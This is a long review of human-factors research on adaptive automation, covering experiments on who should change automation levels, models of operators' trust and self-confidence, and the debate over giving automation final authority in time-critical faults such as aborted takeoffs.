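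Automating a task doesn't necessarily reduce operators' fatigue. Harris, Hancock and colleagues (1995), in *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation*, had people do a tracking task while also managing resources and monitoring several displays. When the tracking was automated, participants managed resources better and monitored the displays more accurately but more slowly. They reported a lower workload, but their fatigue grew as much as it did under manual control. Over a long shift, an operator might find the workload manageable while becoming less able to judge when the level of automation should change.

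The rate of switching complicates these comparisons as well. *Operator versus computer control of adaptive automation* (Molloy, Wong and colleagues, 1993) reports experiments with several simultaneous flight tasks and concludes that periods of automation can be too long or too short to give the full benefit. Operators and computers rarely switch at the same rate, as Montgomery's figures suggest, so an advantage that seems to come from better decisions may come only from a better switching rate.

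### Army aviators who could refuse the change

Vogl and colleagues recently compared system-made and operator-made changes in their experiment with 24 Army aviators, in which a workload model triggered the system's changes. The aviators watched for warning lights, answered radio messages, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced the fuel in two tanks. The computer could take over any of these tasks but did them only about as well as a beginner, so handing everything over was a poor strategy.

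In half of the ten-minute sessions, the computer made the changes and the aviators could not start or reverse any. In the other half, the aviators decided, but the computer turned a switch red to suggest handing over a task and green to suggest taking it back. This is closer to Montgomery's signals than to Kidwell's window, because the aviators did not have to recognise their own overload.

The researchers paused the simulation at intervals to ask operators about the situation. The questions covered perception (such as which warning lights were on), comprehension of the wider situation, and projection into the near future. In half the sessions under each arrangement, a panel displayed the estimated workload and the thresholds for changing the level of automation. The figures here average the sessions with and without that panel.

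| Measure | Computer makes the change | Aviator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Radio task score (out of 100) | 44 | 69 |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 62 | 61 |

The aviators' comprehension was much better when they made the decisions, but their perception was slightly worse. Both differences were statistically significant. One explanation is that deciding whether to accept a suggestion makes people think about the overall situation and briefly distracts them from the details.

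The comprehension result may exaggerate the benefit. One of the questions asked which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and aviators who had flipped the switches themselves would remember that more easily than those who had to read it off the display. Knowing which tasks are automated prevents mode errors, but a better memory for one's own actions is a narrower gain than a better understanding of the flight. Scoring questions about the automation separately from questions about the tasks would show which of these improved.

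The radio task gives stronger evidence, because the score does not depend on memory for the switches. Of the four tasks, only this one showed a significant difference between the two arrangements. To answer a radio message, the aviator has to listen for a callsign, then set the radio, the channel and the frequency. An aviator who controls the switch can finish the message first, but a computer could easily spoil the answer by taking over or handing back the radio halfway through. If that is the reason, a rule that forbids changes in the middle of a message might remove much of the difference without giving the aviator the decision.

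Workload hardly differed, although Vogl and colleagues had predicted that it would be lower when the aviators decided. It could also have been higher, because adaptable automation gives pilots an extra task when they may already have too much to do, as Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) warned in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*. Kidwell's participants did report a higher workload. The aviators probably didn't because a coloured switch showed them when to consider a change and which task to change, leaving them only one decision. The model's estimate of the work they were doing varied far more between aviators when they decided than when the system did (standard deviations of about 8 points, compared with 1 to 2). Some aviators apparently accepted much less help than others. An adaptive system makes people's workloads more alike, which is an advantage if the main danger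 is that a few pilots will be overloaded, but a drawback if pilots know what suits them.

Aviators also looked less at automated tasks when they had handed those tasks to the computer themselves. They spent about 13% of the measured time looking at the fuel task while it was automated, compared with 26% when the computer made the changes in automation. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as a sign of trust. It could also reflect how long the fuel task was automated, since a longer period gives aviators more opportunity to watch it.

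They recommend that designers let the pilot decide and leave out the information panel by default. The evidence for letting the pilot decide is stronger than the evidence for leaving out the panel. They say that pilots predicted what would happen next better without the panel, but their published averages show the reverse (0.63 with the panel and 0.29 without it). The panel did lower comprehension and raise a combined measure of workload, so there is still a case against showing it all the time.

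The experiment also compared operator control with a strict form of adaptive automation that the pilot could not overrule. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled studies of adaptive automation published between 2000 and 2025 and found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. Trust developed better when operators could understand a change and quickly override it. Changes triggered by performance, as in Kidwell's experiment, were riskier when they were badly timed or hard to understand. Vogl's aviators might have done better under the computer's control if they could have reversed its changes, and Kidwell's participants might have done better with a different trigger.

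Many drivers already change their car's level of automation during a journey by turning cruise control and lane-keeping on and off. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) examined how distraction and a complex road affect drivers' use of adaptive cruise control in a simulator. It argues that the level in use at a given moment matters more for everyday safety than the fixed level in the car's specifications, and that the car could also adjust the level to the state of the driver and the road. Testing that idea properly would require a comparison like the one Kidwell and colleagues made with drones, with the same drivers using both operator-made and system-made changes.

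The main comparisons differ in how much of each change they left to the operator.

| Experiment | Task | Sample | Who changed the level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidwell and colleagues | Supervising simulated drones | The same participants under both arrangements | An algorithm, or the operator | Operators who set the level noticed slightly more unexpected changes and were more confident, but had a higher workload and were slightly slower with pictures |
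| Montgomery, first experiment | Running a fictional plant | 17 students | The student, the computer, or the computer with the student taking back control | Students who did the switching made the fewest mode errors; their lead in points disappeared after a correction for the scoring rules |
| Montgomery, second experiment | Running a fictional plant | 18 students | The student, the student at the computer's signal, or the computer with the student taking back control | Signalled students caught fewer gauge warnings than under automatic takeover, with no significant difference in mode errors |
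| Vogl and colleagues | Four cockpit-like tasks | 24 Army aviators | The computer, or the aviator at the computer's suggestion | Aviators who decided had better comprehension and radio scores, slightly worse perception and about the same workload |

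## How trust and self-confidence determine reliance on automation

Vogl's Army aviators all had the same aid and tasks, yet some apparently accepted much less help than others. The best-known explanation for such differences is that people compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in their own skill, and hand over a task when their trust exceeds their confidence. Lee and Moray proposed this in 1992, after an experiment at the University of Illinois in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant.

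### Faults in a pasteurisation plant

Pasteurisation heats a liquid enough to kill germs without spoiling it. The simulated plant had two pumps and a heater, and the operator could run each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, so this was adaptable automation with only two levels for each controller. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe a later version of the plant, in which one pump moved orange juice and the other steam. Operators tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to send it through again.

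*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarises the 1992 experiment. Participants did 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, the researchers introduced faults that kept a pump from responding accurately. Participants' trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply when it failed.

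Trust also took time to recover. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis on four experiments with the plant, found that the effects of both brief and lasting faults were spread over several trials. Lee and Moray described the changes with an equation, which in simplified form is:

trust now = φ × previous trust + A × current performance − B × current fault

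Here φ is the share of trust carried over from the previous trial, and A and B are weights estimated from the data. According to Gao and Lee, a φ of about 0.5 fitted the earlier results well. At that value, if a brief fault lowers an operator's trust by six points, trust is still three points below its earlier level after one good trial and one and a half points below after two.

The equation includes only one previous trial. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) explains that Lee and Moray tried adding earlier trials, but these did not improve the fit. Older faults still affect the result because they have already lowered trust on the previous trial.

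The rating instructions may have strengthened the link between trust and performance. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out that participants were asked to "assess the plant's performance" by its predictability and dependability and by their faith and trust in it. People who think they are rating performance will naturally give a lower rating after a bad trial.

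### From rated trust to observed use

In the 1992 experiment, participants who trusted the automation more did not use it more. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists three correlations between trust and use from that experiment, all between −0.17 and −0.23. With 18 participants, correlations this small could easily be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that trust alone determined use.

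Lee and Moray looked at how operators changed their methods after a fault, and suggested that self-confidence also mattered. On this view, an operator who rates their trust in the automatic pump at six out of ten will leave it on if they rate their confidence in controlling the pump themselves at four, but will take over if they rate it at eight.

Because the idea came from results the researchers had already seen, it needed a new test. In the second experiment of the thesis, Lee collected ratings of both trust and self-confidence and fitted this model to operators' use of each controller:

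use now = φ × previous use + A × (trust − self-confidence) + individual bias + random variation

- Use is the percentage of the trial during which the automatic controller is on.
- Previous use is the same percentage for the trial before, and φ is the share of it that carries over.
- Trust minus self-confidence is the difference between the operator's two ratings, and A is the weight it receives.
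- Individual bias is a constant for each operator. It is higher for someone who tends to favour automation whatever their ratings, and lower for someone who prefers manual control.
- Random variation covers everything else.

The following example shows why use lags behind trust. Suppose φ is 0.5, A is 5, and the operator's bias is 20. Their self-confidence stays at 4. Their trust starts at 8, falls to 2 during a brief fault, and then regains half of the remaining loss on each trial.

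| Trial | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Use of the automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 (fault) | 2 | −2 | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 7.25 | 3.25 | 65% |

On trial 2, the operator trusts the controller less than they trust themselves but still uses it half the time, because 40 points of use carry over from trial 1 (0.5 × 80 − 5 × 2 + 20 = 50). On trial 3, trust more than doubles, but use stays the same because less use carries over from trial 2. By trial 5, the operator has regained almost 90% of the lost trust but only half of the lost use.

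Lee's model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. In the third experiment, it also described use under different faults, and operators' individual biases matched their general attitudes towards automation.

These percentages are high, but they apply to the whole model. If operators tend to leave a controller as it is, their previous use will predict much of their present use, whatever they think of the machine. The bias term likewise accounts for lasting differences between people. Refitting the model without the comparison of trust and self-confidence would show how much that comparison improves the fit.

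Gao and Lee explain the lag differently. They used data from 24 people who ran the orange juice plant while faults affected automatic control at some times and manual control at others. Within a trial, each operator usually used automatic control either all the time or not at all. An average use of 50% may therefore mean that half the operators had switched to manual control.

In Gao and Lee's model, an operator using the automation switches to manual control only when self-confidence exceeds trust by a certain margin, and switches back only when trust exceeds self-confidence by the same margin. When the difference is smaller, the operator keeps the current method, so two people with the same trust and self-confidence can make opposite choices if one was already using the automation and the other was not. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in each of four conditions, but Gao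 and Lee chose some of its settings to fit the same data.

### How well the comparison predicts use

In a thesis, Patton averaged published correlations between people's rated trust in automation and how often they used it or followed its advice. The thesis gives the average as 0.15 in one place and as 0.13 and 0.11 in others. Even at 0.15, trust would explain only about 2% of the variation in reliance.

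This is less of a problem for Lee's model than it seems, because most of these correlations compare different people, while the model describes changes within each person over time. Two operators may both use a controller more whenever their trust in it rises, but the more trusting one may still use it less overall because they are also more self-confident or prefer to work by hand.

Patton then ran three experiments in which people could turn an aid on or off. In the first, about 150 students matched the codes on packages and sent off trucks as they filled up. The aid told them when a truck was full and was right for 13 of every 15 trucks. When Patton made the codes harder to match, accuracy on the packages fell from 93% to 81%, and the students sent off fewer trucks on time. However, neither their confidence in handling the trucks by hand nor the number who turned on the aid changed much.

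Students who never used the aid had less trust in it and more self-confidence than the others, as Lee and Moray's idea predicts. But more than half the students turned the aid on, even though average self-confidence was about one point higher than average trust. A six for trust need not mean the same as a six for self-confidence, so there is no reason to expect people to switch exactly when the two ratings are equal. The students also gave their ratings after choosing whether to use the aid, and managing without it may have made some of them more confident.

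In the third experiment, 86 people watched moving ships on a screen and tried to work out which one was hostile and whether it was hunting or shadowing their own ship.

| Measure | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Trust minus self-confidence (points) | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Trials with the aid turned on | 45% | 78% | 83% |

These averages fit the idea well. With two ships, trust and self-confidence were almost equal, and people used the aid about half the time. With more ships, they used it much more, mainly because their self-confidence fell. Their trust in the aid rose only slightly.

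The difference between trust and self-confidence was much worse at predicting what individuals did, explaining about 10% of the variance in use, little more than self-confidence alone. The number of ships also predicted use after Patton took both ratings into account, so people were responding to some aspect of the task's difficulty that their ratings did not capture.

How often people used the aid seems to have depended less on their actual skill than on how skilled they thought they were. In Patton's second experiment, which used the same kind of task, the aid raised average accuracy from 26% to 43%, but people's accuracy without the aid had practically no correlation (0.007) with how often they turned it on.

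### Advice that people can partly follow

The controllers in the pasteurisation plant were either on or off, but an operator can choose how much weight to give a computer's advice. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tested whether the comparison between trust and self-confidence also predicts how people use advice. Eighty students used the lengths of vertical bars in pictures to decide whether a product was faulty. They first did this alone, then with an aid that recommended rejecting or passing each product.

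Half the students had an aid that was right 90% of the time, which was more accurate than the students were, and the other half had one that was right 70% of the time. During the main trials, half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right. The table gives *d′*, the measure of accuracy that Thropp and colleagues used.

| Aid | Aid alone | Students alone | Together, without feedback | Together, with feedback |
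|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Weaker | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students working alone, although they could have done much better by accepting all its advice. With feedback, they were nearly as accurate as the aid. Students with the weaker aid trusted it less than they trusted themselves, so they should have worked alone. Instead, they followed some of its advice and did worse than they had without it.

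Wiczorek and Meyer measured students' use of the aid by how far its advice shifted the point at which they rejected a product. Students who trusted the aid more were more influenced by its advice to pass a product (a correlation of 0.31), but not by its advice to reject one. Self-confidence did not predict the influence of either kind of advice. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that their results do not support the comparison. They suggest that students treated the aid as a team member and so felt that they should give its advice some weight but also contribute themselves. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, since all the students had the same responsibility.

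They also argue that the students should have ignored the weaker aid, which is right only if the aid tended to make mistakes on the same products as the students. If its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, the students could have relied on their own judgement when a product was clearly good or faulty and followed the aid in doubtful cases. With the best possible weighting, this would have raised accuracy from about 81% to about 84%. The students may therefore simply have given the aid too much weight. A rule based only on whether the person or the machine is better doesn't specify how to combine their judgements.

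Feedback changed how students used the better aid but not how much they said they trusted it. Their average trust was 3.4 out of 5 with feedback and 3.3 without it. According to the paper's abstract, feedback increased trust, but the detailed results show no significant effect. If the researchers had collected only trust ratings, they would have missed most of the benefit of feedback.

*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines the effect of feedback when the automation's reliability changes during use. Feedback may then be harder to interpret, because an operator who learns that an answer was wrong still has to work out whether the aid has become less reliable or has just made one of its usual mistakes.

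### When reliability rises or falls

Lee and Moray studied a machine that usually worked but sometimes failed. A system that learns during use may instead start badly and improve. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested how trust changes as reliability rises or falls. They had 98 people judge whether a picture made of small squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. The colours were split 51 to 49, and each picture was visible for only 1.2 seconds. Before each picture, a computer recommended an answer. Over six blocks of 50 pictures, its reliability fell from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for the other. Nobody told the participants whether they or the computer had been right.

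Trust fell in both groups. People whose aid improved trusted it steadily less, even though their own accuracy rose with its reliability. They probably benefited from its advice while rating it lower, although Rittenberg and colleagues did not directly measure how much people used the aid.

In a second experiment, another 49 people started with an aid that was 70% reliable. Their trust rose over the first four blocks, as the aid improved to 100%, and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start working with automation only once it is reliable enough, and suggest about 70% as a target.

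That figure is uncertain because the researchers recruited the second group separately. In the first block, this group trusted its 70% reliable aid less than the earlier group had trusted an aid that was right only half the time. The pictures were so difficult that, without feedback, people had little way to tell how reliable the aid was. An operator who learns the outcome of each decision might notice the improvement.

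Trust followed reliability more closely when people were more self-confident, perhaps because they felt better able to judge the aid. Rittenberg and colleagues connect this with a 2023 experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which trust predicted use better among self-confident people. Lee and Moray's idea could explain that result, since someone with very little self-confidence will use an aid at almost any level of trust. In Patton's third experiment, however, trust mattered less to use of the aid when self-confidence was high.

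Trust and self-confidence may also be hard to separate in ratings. Yang and colleagues had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before, first alone and then with advice from an aid. After each answer, people rated their trust in the aid. Trust rose more after correct advice if they had been wrong on their own, and fell more after bad advice if their final answer was wrong. The aid's failures also changed trust more than its successes did. A trust rating therefore seems to include some comparison with the person's own performance, so subtracting self-confidence from it may count that performance twice.

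### What people base their trust on

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), Muir and Moray also used a simulated pasteurisation plant to study which qualities of a machine lead people to trust it. They found that operators based their trust ratings mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, and that trust depended first on faith, then on dependability, and finally on predictability. Faith is the belief that a machine will cope with situations the operator has not yet seen. Dependability is how far the operator can count on it, and predictability is how consistently it behaves.

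This order would be surprising, because it means that people start with faith in what they haven't seen and only later consider the behavior they have observed. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the study with undergraduates and a newly programmed plant. They found that dependability, rather than faith, was the best predictor of overall trust.

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, found the same in three experiments, which were the repeated study, a later version with engineering students, and a driving simulator experiment. Trust again recovered after a fault once the machine had worked properly for a while. This suggests that designers should tell new operators how dependable a machine is, since operators seem to care about that from the start.

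However, the repeated study had only 12 participants, all male. Questions about dependability and trust are so similar that people may give nearly the same answer to both. When several ratings rise and fall together, chance can determine which one best predicts trust in a small sample. These analyses predict a trust rating from other ratings, so none of them shows that operators who find a machine dependable will use it more.

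### When the comparison leads to a poor choice

People who compare their trust in automation with their self-confidence will choose well only if both beliefs are accurate enough. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust between people and in machines, Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between trust and a machine's real abilities. Poor calibration can lead to misuse, where people rely on automation when they shouldn't, or disuse, where they reject automation that would help. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. They also mention paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers, an example of disuse.

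Suppose a drone operator classifies 70% of pictures correctly by hand and the computer classifies 80% correctly. The operator uses whichever they believe is more accurate.

| | Self-confidence accurate (70%) | Self-confidence too high (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust accurate (80%) | Uses the computer; 80% correct | Works by hand; 70% correct |
| Trust too low (60%) | Works by hand; 70% correct | Works by hand; 70% correct |

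Overestimating one's own accuracy or underestimating the computer's is enough to cause disuse of the automation. If an operator makes both mistakes, correcting only one does not help. An operator who learns that their own accuracy is 70% but still believes the computer's is 60% will keep working by hand. Feedback that reports only the operator's own errors could therefore correct their self-confidence without changing what they do.

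An operator can also make the right choice while misjudging both the computer's accuracy and their own, so the right choice does not show that their trust is well calibrated. An operator who believes the computer is 95% accurate and they are 90% accurate will use the computer, but will expect only one error in every 20 pictures when there are really four. They may become complacent and miss errors they could have caught.

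Operators can hold mistaken beliefs about the automation or their own skill for a long time, because choosing manual or automatic control limits what they can learn about the other. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can observe at any time, such as a radar display, from automation they can judge only while using it, such as the sorter on a photocopier. An operator who turns off the second kind after a fault does not see that it has started working again. An operator who always leaves a task to the computer may not notice their own skill declining. A designer could help by letting the automation run in the background and displaying what it would have done.

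Lee and See add that trust can be too coarse or too general. Coarse trust changes little even when a machine's abilities change a lot. An operator who rates the picture software seven out of ten whether it is right 60% or 90% of the time will rely on it equally in both cases. When trust is too general, the operator does not distinguish between a machine's functions. If a drone plans a bad route, the operator may also stop using its picture software, although nothing is wrong with that software.

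The comparison can also lead to the wrong choice when both beliefs are accurate, because it leaves out time. Suppose the operator is right about 85% of pictures and the computer about 80%. The operator should then classify pictures by hand if nothing else needs attention. But if each picture takes 12 seconds and another drone needs a new route, the mission may go better if the computer classifies them. Conversely, Lee and See point out that operators may trust an automatic system and intend to use it but not have time to turn it on. Low use in a busy period may therefore reflect the effort of changing the level more than a lack of trust.

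### Estimating both beliefs from behaviour

An adaptive system could offer better help if it could infer why an operator was leaving an aid off, but operators cannot give ratings every minute. Researchers have therefore tried to predict trust from what happens during the task. Raeth and Reising adapted Lee and Moray's work to predict how much fighter pilots would trust a decision aid and how much work they would hand over to it. To prepare for a cockpit demonstration, they added the danger of the situation and the effects of several past events to the model. They based these additions on their reading of earlier research and had not yet tested them with pilots.

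*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) presents a Bayesian model that revises its estimate of a person's trust as new evidence arrives. Yang and colleagues describe three regularities behind this line of work. A person's trust depends on what it was a moment earlier, changes more after failures than after successes, and stabilizes as the person gains experience with the same machine.

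Estimating self-confidence as well as trust is harder, because the use of automation reflects only the difference between them. In Lee's model, an operator with a trust of 8 and a self-confidence of 4 will behave the same as one with a trust of 6 and a self-confidence of 2, if their biases and previous use are the same. A system that records only when they turn the aid on cannot distinguish the two operators. This matters when an operator leaves a good aid off. If they distrust it, the system could show them the aid's recent results, but if they are overconfident, showing them their own mistakes would work better.

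The timing of a change in use can suggest whether trust or self-confidence caused it. An operator who turns off an aid just after it fails has probably lost trust in it, while one who turns it on after making several mistakes has probably lost self-confidence. Eye movements could also help, since operators in the fourth experiment of Lee's thesis checked automation more often when they did not trust it. But across the few eye-movement studies that Patton reviewed, the average correlation between trust and looking at the automation was only −0.31, which explains about 10% of the variance. Operators may also look at a display because the task is urgent or the display has just changed. Asking operators to rate both trust and self-confidence during quiet periods would separate the two more reliably, but the ratings could be out of date by the next busy period.

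## Who should act when a fault leaves little time

An operator with minutes to spare can weigh trust in the automation against self-confidence before deciding who does a task. A burst pipe or a failed engine may leave only a few seconds, and an operator who uses them to decide whether to hand over control has no time to deal with the fault. Neville Moray, who with Lee had proposed that comparison, later worked with the Japanese engineers Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh to test whether people handle such faults better when the computer may act without waiting for them.

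### Leaks and breaks in a simulated heating plant

Thirty computer science students ran a simulated central heating plant called SCARLETT in the main experiment of *Adaptive Automation, Trust, and Self-Confidence in Fault Management of Time-Critical Tasks* (Moray, Inagaki and Itoh, 2000). They controlled the temperature of an apartment's heating by hand and dealt with faults in the pipes. They were supposed to send a repair crew to a leak, which lost part of the flow, but shut down the whole plant after a break, which lost all of it. The two were hard to tell apart because the symptoms depended on the fault's size and location and on the pump speed.

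When a fault occurred, the computer flashed a red light at the spot and displayed a diagnosis with a recommended action. The light was in the right place, but the diagnosis could be wrong, labelling a break as a leak or a leak as a break. The diagnoses were always right for one group of students, right 90% of the time for another, and right 70% of the time for a third.

Every student worked in two modes. In manual mode, the computer recommended actions but carried them out only on command. In adaptive mode, a critical event, the fault itself, triggered the computer's authority to also send the repair crew or shut down the plant without a command.

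The researchers counted an accident when a reservoir was heated dry, a pump ran with nothing to pump, water flooded the floor, or the water reaching the apartments was too hot or too cold. Students had far more accidents in manual mode than in adaptive mode (p = 0.002), and the reliability of the diagnoses also had a significant effect on accidents. The students had trouble controlling the temperature only while managing a fault.

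Needless shutdowns became rarer as the diagnoses became more reliable, though how much rarer differed between the two modes. The main argument for leaving the decision to the students is that they were able to prevent needless shutdowns. A computer that misdiagnoses a leak as a break and acts at once shuts down a plant that could have kept running.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off between the two kinds of error. Suppose leaks and breaks are equally common, and an accident is as bad as five needless shutdowns. If diagnoses are right 70% of the time, there is still a 30% chance of a break when the message says "Leak!"

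| Action after a "Leak!" message | Expected cost, 70% reliable | Expected cost, 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running and send the crew | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Shut down | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

At 70%, the cheaper choice is to shut down regardless of the message, although most shutdowns after a "Leak!" message would be unnecessary. At 90%, following the message is cheaper. An operator who can check the gauges may do better than either rule, but only if the fault leaves time to check.

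Reliability strongly affected the students' trust in the automation but not their self-confidence. Under Lee and Moray's model of reliance, students who received poor diagnoses should therefore have relied on the automation less because they trusted it less, rather than because they were more confident in themselves. But the self-confidence question was about controlling the process by hand, and students could learn little about their ability to do that from the accuracy of the computer's diagnoses. Their answers might have been different if the question had been about diagnosing faults.

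Moray, Inagaki and Itoh concluded that automation must have final authority for decisions and actions when time is critical. Their results support only the narrower claim that letting this computer act prevented accidents in this plant, when the alternative was a student who also had to control the temperature. Trained operators might have needed less help, and the accident count left out the cost of needless shutdowns.

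### Trust after an error or a disagreement

A computer with this authority is of little use if operators dislike it enough to switch it off. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) analysed ratings of trust in automation that could change its own level and act without permission. As in the main experiment, trust was higher when the automation was more reliable.

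They also fitted a first-order lag model of the same form as Lee and Moray's equation for trust in the pasteurisation plant. Itoh and colleagues found that trust fell when the automation made a mistake, and also when it was right but the operator disagreed with it.

With invented numbers on a ten-point scale, the model might be:

trust now = 0.5 × previous trust + 4 − 2 (if the automation was wrong) − 1 (if it was right but the operator disagreed)

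| Fault | What happened | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automation right, operator agreed | 8 |
| 2 | Automation wrong | 6 |
| 3 | Automation right, operator agreed | 7 |
| 4 | Automation right, operator disagreed | 6.5 |
| 5 | Automation right, operator agreed | 7.25 |

If the operator had agreed at the fourth fault, trust would have risen to 7.5 (0.5 × 7 + 4). Trust instead fell to 6.5, even though the automation had been right twice in a row. At the fifth fault, half of that one-point difference remains.

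Disagreement may be especially damaging in an emergency. Suppose the computer correctly diagnoses a break and shuts down the plant, but the operator thinks it was a leak. The floor stays dry, as the operator would also have expected after a leak. By preventing the accident, the computer has removed the most convincing evidence that it was right. The operator would need to check the flow readings behind the diagnosis afterwards, since there was no time to do so before.

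Itoh and colleagues separately studied cases where the automation took a safety action and the operator could not intervene. Operators' trust did not decline if the automation was 100% reliable, but it tended to fall if the automation was highly reliable but made occasional mistakes. This is a problem for designers because no real system is perfect. Itoh and colleagues concluded that situation awareness is important for operators to accept such automation.

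### Must a person always have the last word?

Billings and Woods championed human-centred automation, the principle that a human operator must always have final authority over the automation. One reason is that machines make mistakes. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and a person may know something that the sensors do not detect. Another reason is that if the law and the public hold the pilot or driver responsible for safety, it seems unfair to let a computer take decisions away from them.

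Inagaki accepts both reasons but objects to the words "at all times and on every occasion". In *Supervisory Control and Decision Making*, he argues that people may be unable to decide correctly when the situation changes quickly and time or information is short. He would let automation take a safety action without an order, as long as operators clearly understand when it will act and what it will do.

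Inagaki's examples include two airliner crashes. Near Cali in Colombia in 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 heard a warning that they were about to hit the ground and began an emergency climb. They forgot to retract the speed brakes, wing panels they had raised earlier to help the aircraft descend, and the plane hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the computer should have been allowed to retract them, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together.

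In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot tried to climb while the pilot tried to land, and each applied more force against the other until the aircraft crashed. Inagaki suggests that the crash could have been avoided if the automation could have changed its goal to match the pilot's latest intention.

These cases support fairly modest machine authority, because in both the computer would have helped the pilots do what they were already trying to do. The Nagoya crash could even support human authority, since an autopilot that yielded to the pilot's control inputs would have ended the struggle. Neither crash shows whether a computer should ever stop a pilot from doing something.

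Inagaki also makes a mathematical argument. Let *E* be the set of designs in which a person always has final authority, which means levels 1 to 5 on Sheridan's scale. Let *D* be the larger set that also allows level 6 and above. If *f*(*x*) is how well the system performs under design *x*, then:

the best *f*(*x*) in *D* ≥ the best *f*(*x*) in *E*

The inequality must hold because every design in *E* is also in *D*, and adding options cannot make the best option worse. But the inequality compares only the best designs, and a designer with more options may still choose a bad one. The performance measure also has to include the effects of machine authority on the operator, such as surprise, loss of skill and the effort of watching a computer that might take over. The argument shows that a ban on machine authority needs a justification, and Billings and Woods had offered one.

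### An engine failure on the runway

Inagaki's most detailed case is an engine failure during takeoff. The pilots must decide whether to stop or continue, and the usual rule depends on a speed called V1, which they work out before each takeoff. Below V1, they should stop, because there is enough runway left. From V1 onward, they should continue, because the aircraft can climb on its remaining engines but may not be able to stop before the runway ends.

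The rule is simple, but pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the warning, judge the situation, choose and begin to brake. They must have begun to stop by the time the aircraft reaches V1, so a pilot who is still deciding at that speed is too late to stop.

Pilots rarely abandon a takeoff, and it usually ends well when they do. AIN's *Should Pilots Rethink Go/No Go Decision* (2015) reports figures from an American training guide covering about 430 million takeoffs between 1958 and 2003. Pilots abandoned 143,000 of them, about one in 3,000, and 97 of the abandoned takeoffs ended in a fatal accident or serious damage to the aircraft. According to figures Inagaki cites, 58% of overruns after an abandoned takeoff followed a decision to stop above V1, and pilots could have avoided 80% of the overruns by continuing or braking correctly.

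Inagaki (2000), in *Situation-adaptive autonomy for time-critical takeoff decisions*, compared the expected loss if the pilot decides with the expected loss if a computer decides, given that an engine warning has just appeared. Expected loss is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. The model assumes that:

- the warning may be false;
- a pilot needs time to respond, while the computer acts almost at once;
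- the pilot may take a correct warning for a false one, or a false one for a correct one;
- a pilot who cannot tell will either trust the warning and treat the engine as failed, or distrust it and treat the engine as working;
- a wrong or late decision has a cost that depends on the situation.

The answer changes as the aircraft speeds up.

| When the warning appears | Who can begin to stop by V1 | Who should decide |
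|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Both | The pilot |
| Below V1 but close to it | Both, with little to spare for the pilot | Depends on the circumstances |
| Almost at V1 | Only the computer | Depends on the circumstances |
| Even closer to V1 | Neither | The computer |

The following invented numbers show why. Suppose 80% of warnings are correct, and the pilot believes 95% of those and 50% of the false ones. The loss is 2 units for a needless or slightly delayed stop at low speed, 10 for continuing with a failed engine near V1, and 100 for trying to stop too late.

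Far below V1, the computer stops the aircraft at every warning. One warning in five is false, and a needless stop has a loss of 2, so the computer's expected loss per warning is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The pilot stops for only half of the false warnings, which reduces this loss to 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2. The pilot also dismisses 5% of the correct warnings at first, but still has time to notice the mistake and stop. The delayed stop also has a loss of 2, which adds 0.8 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.08. The pilot's total expected loss is 0.28, lower than the computer's 0.4, so the pilot should decide.

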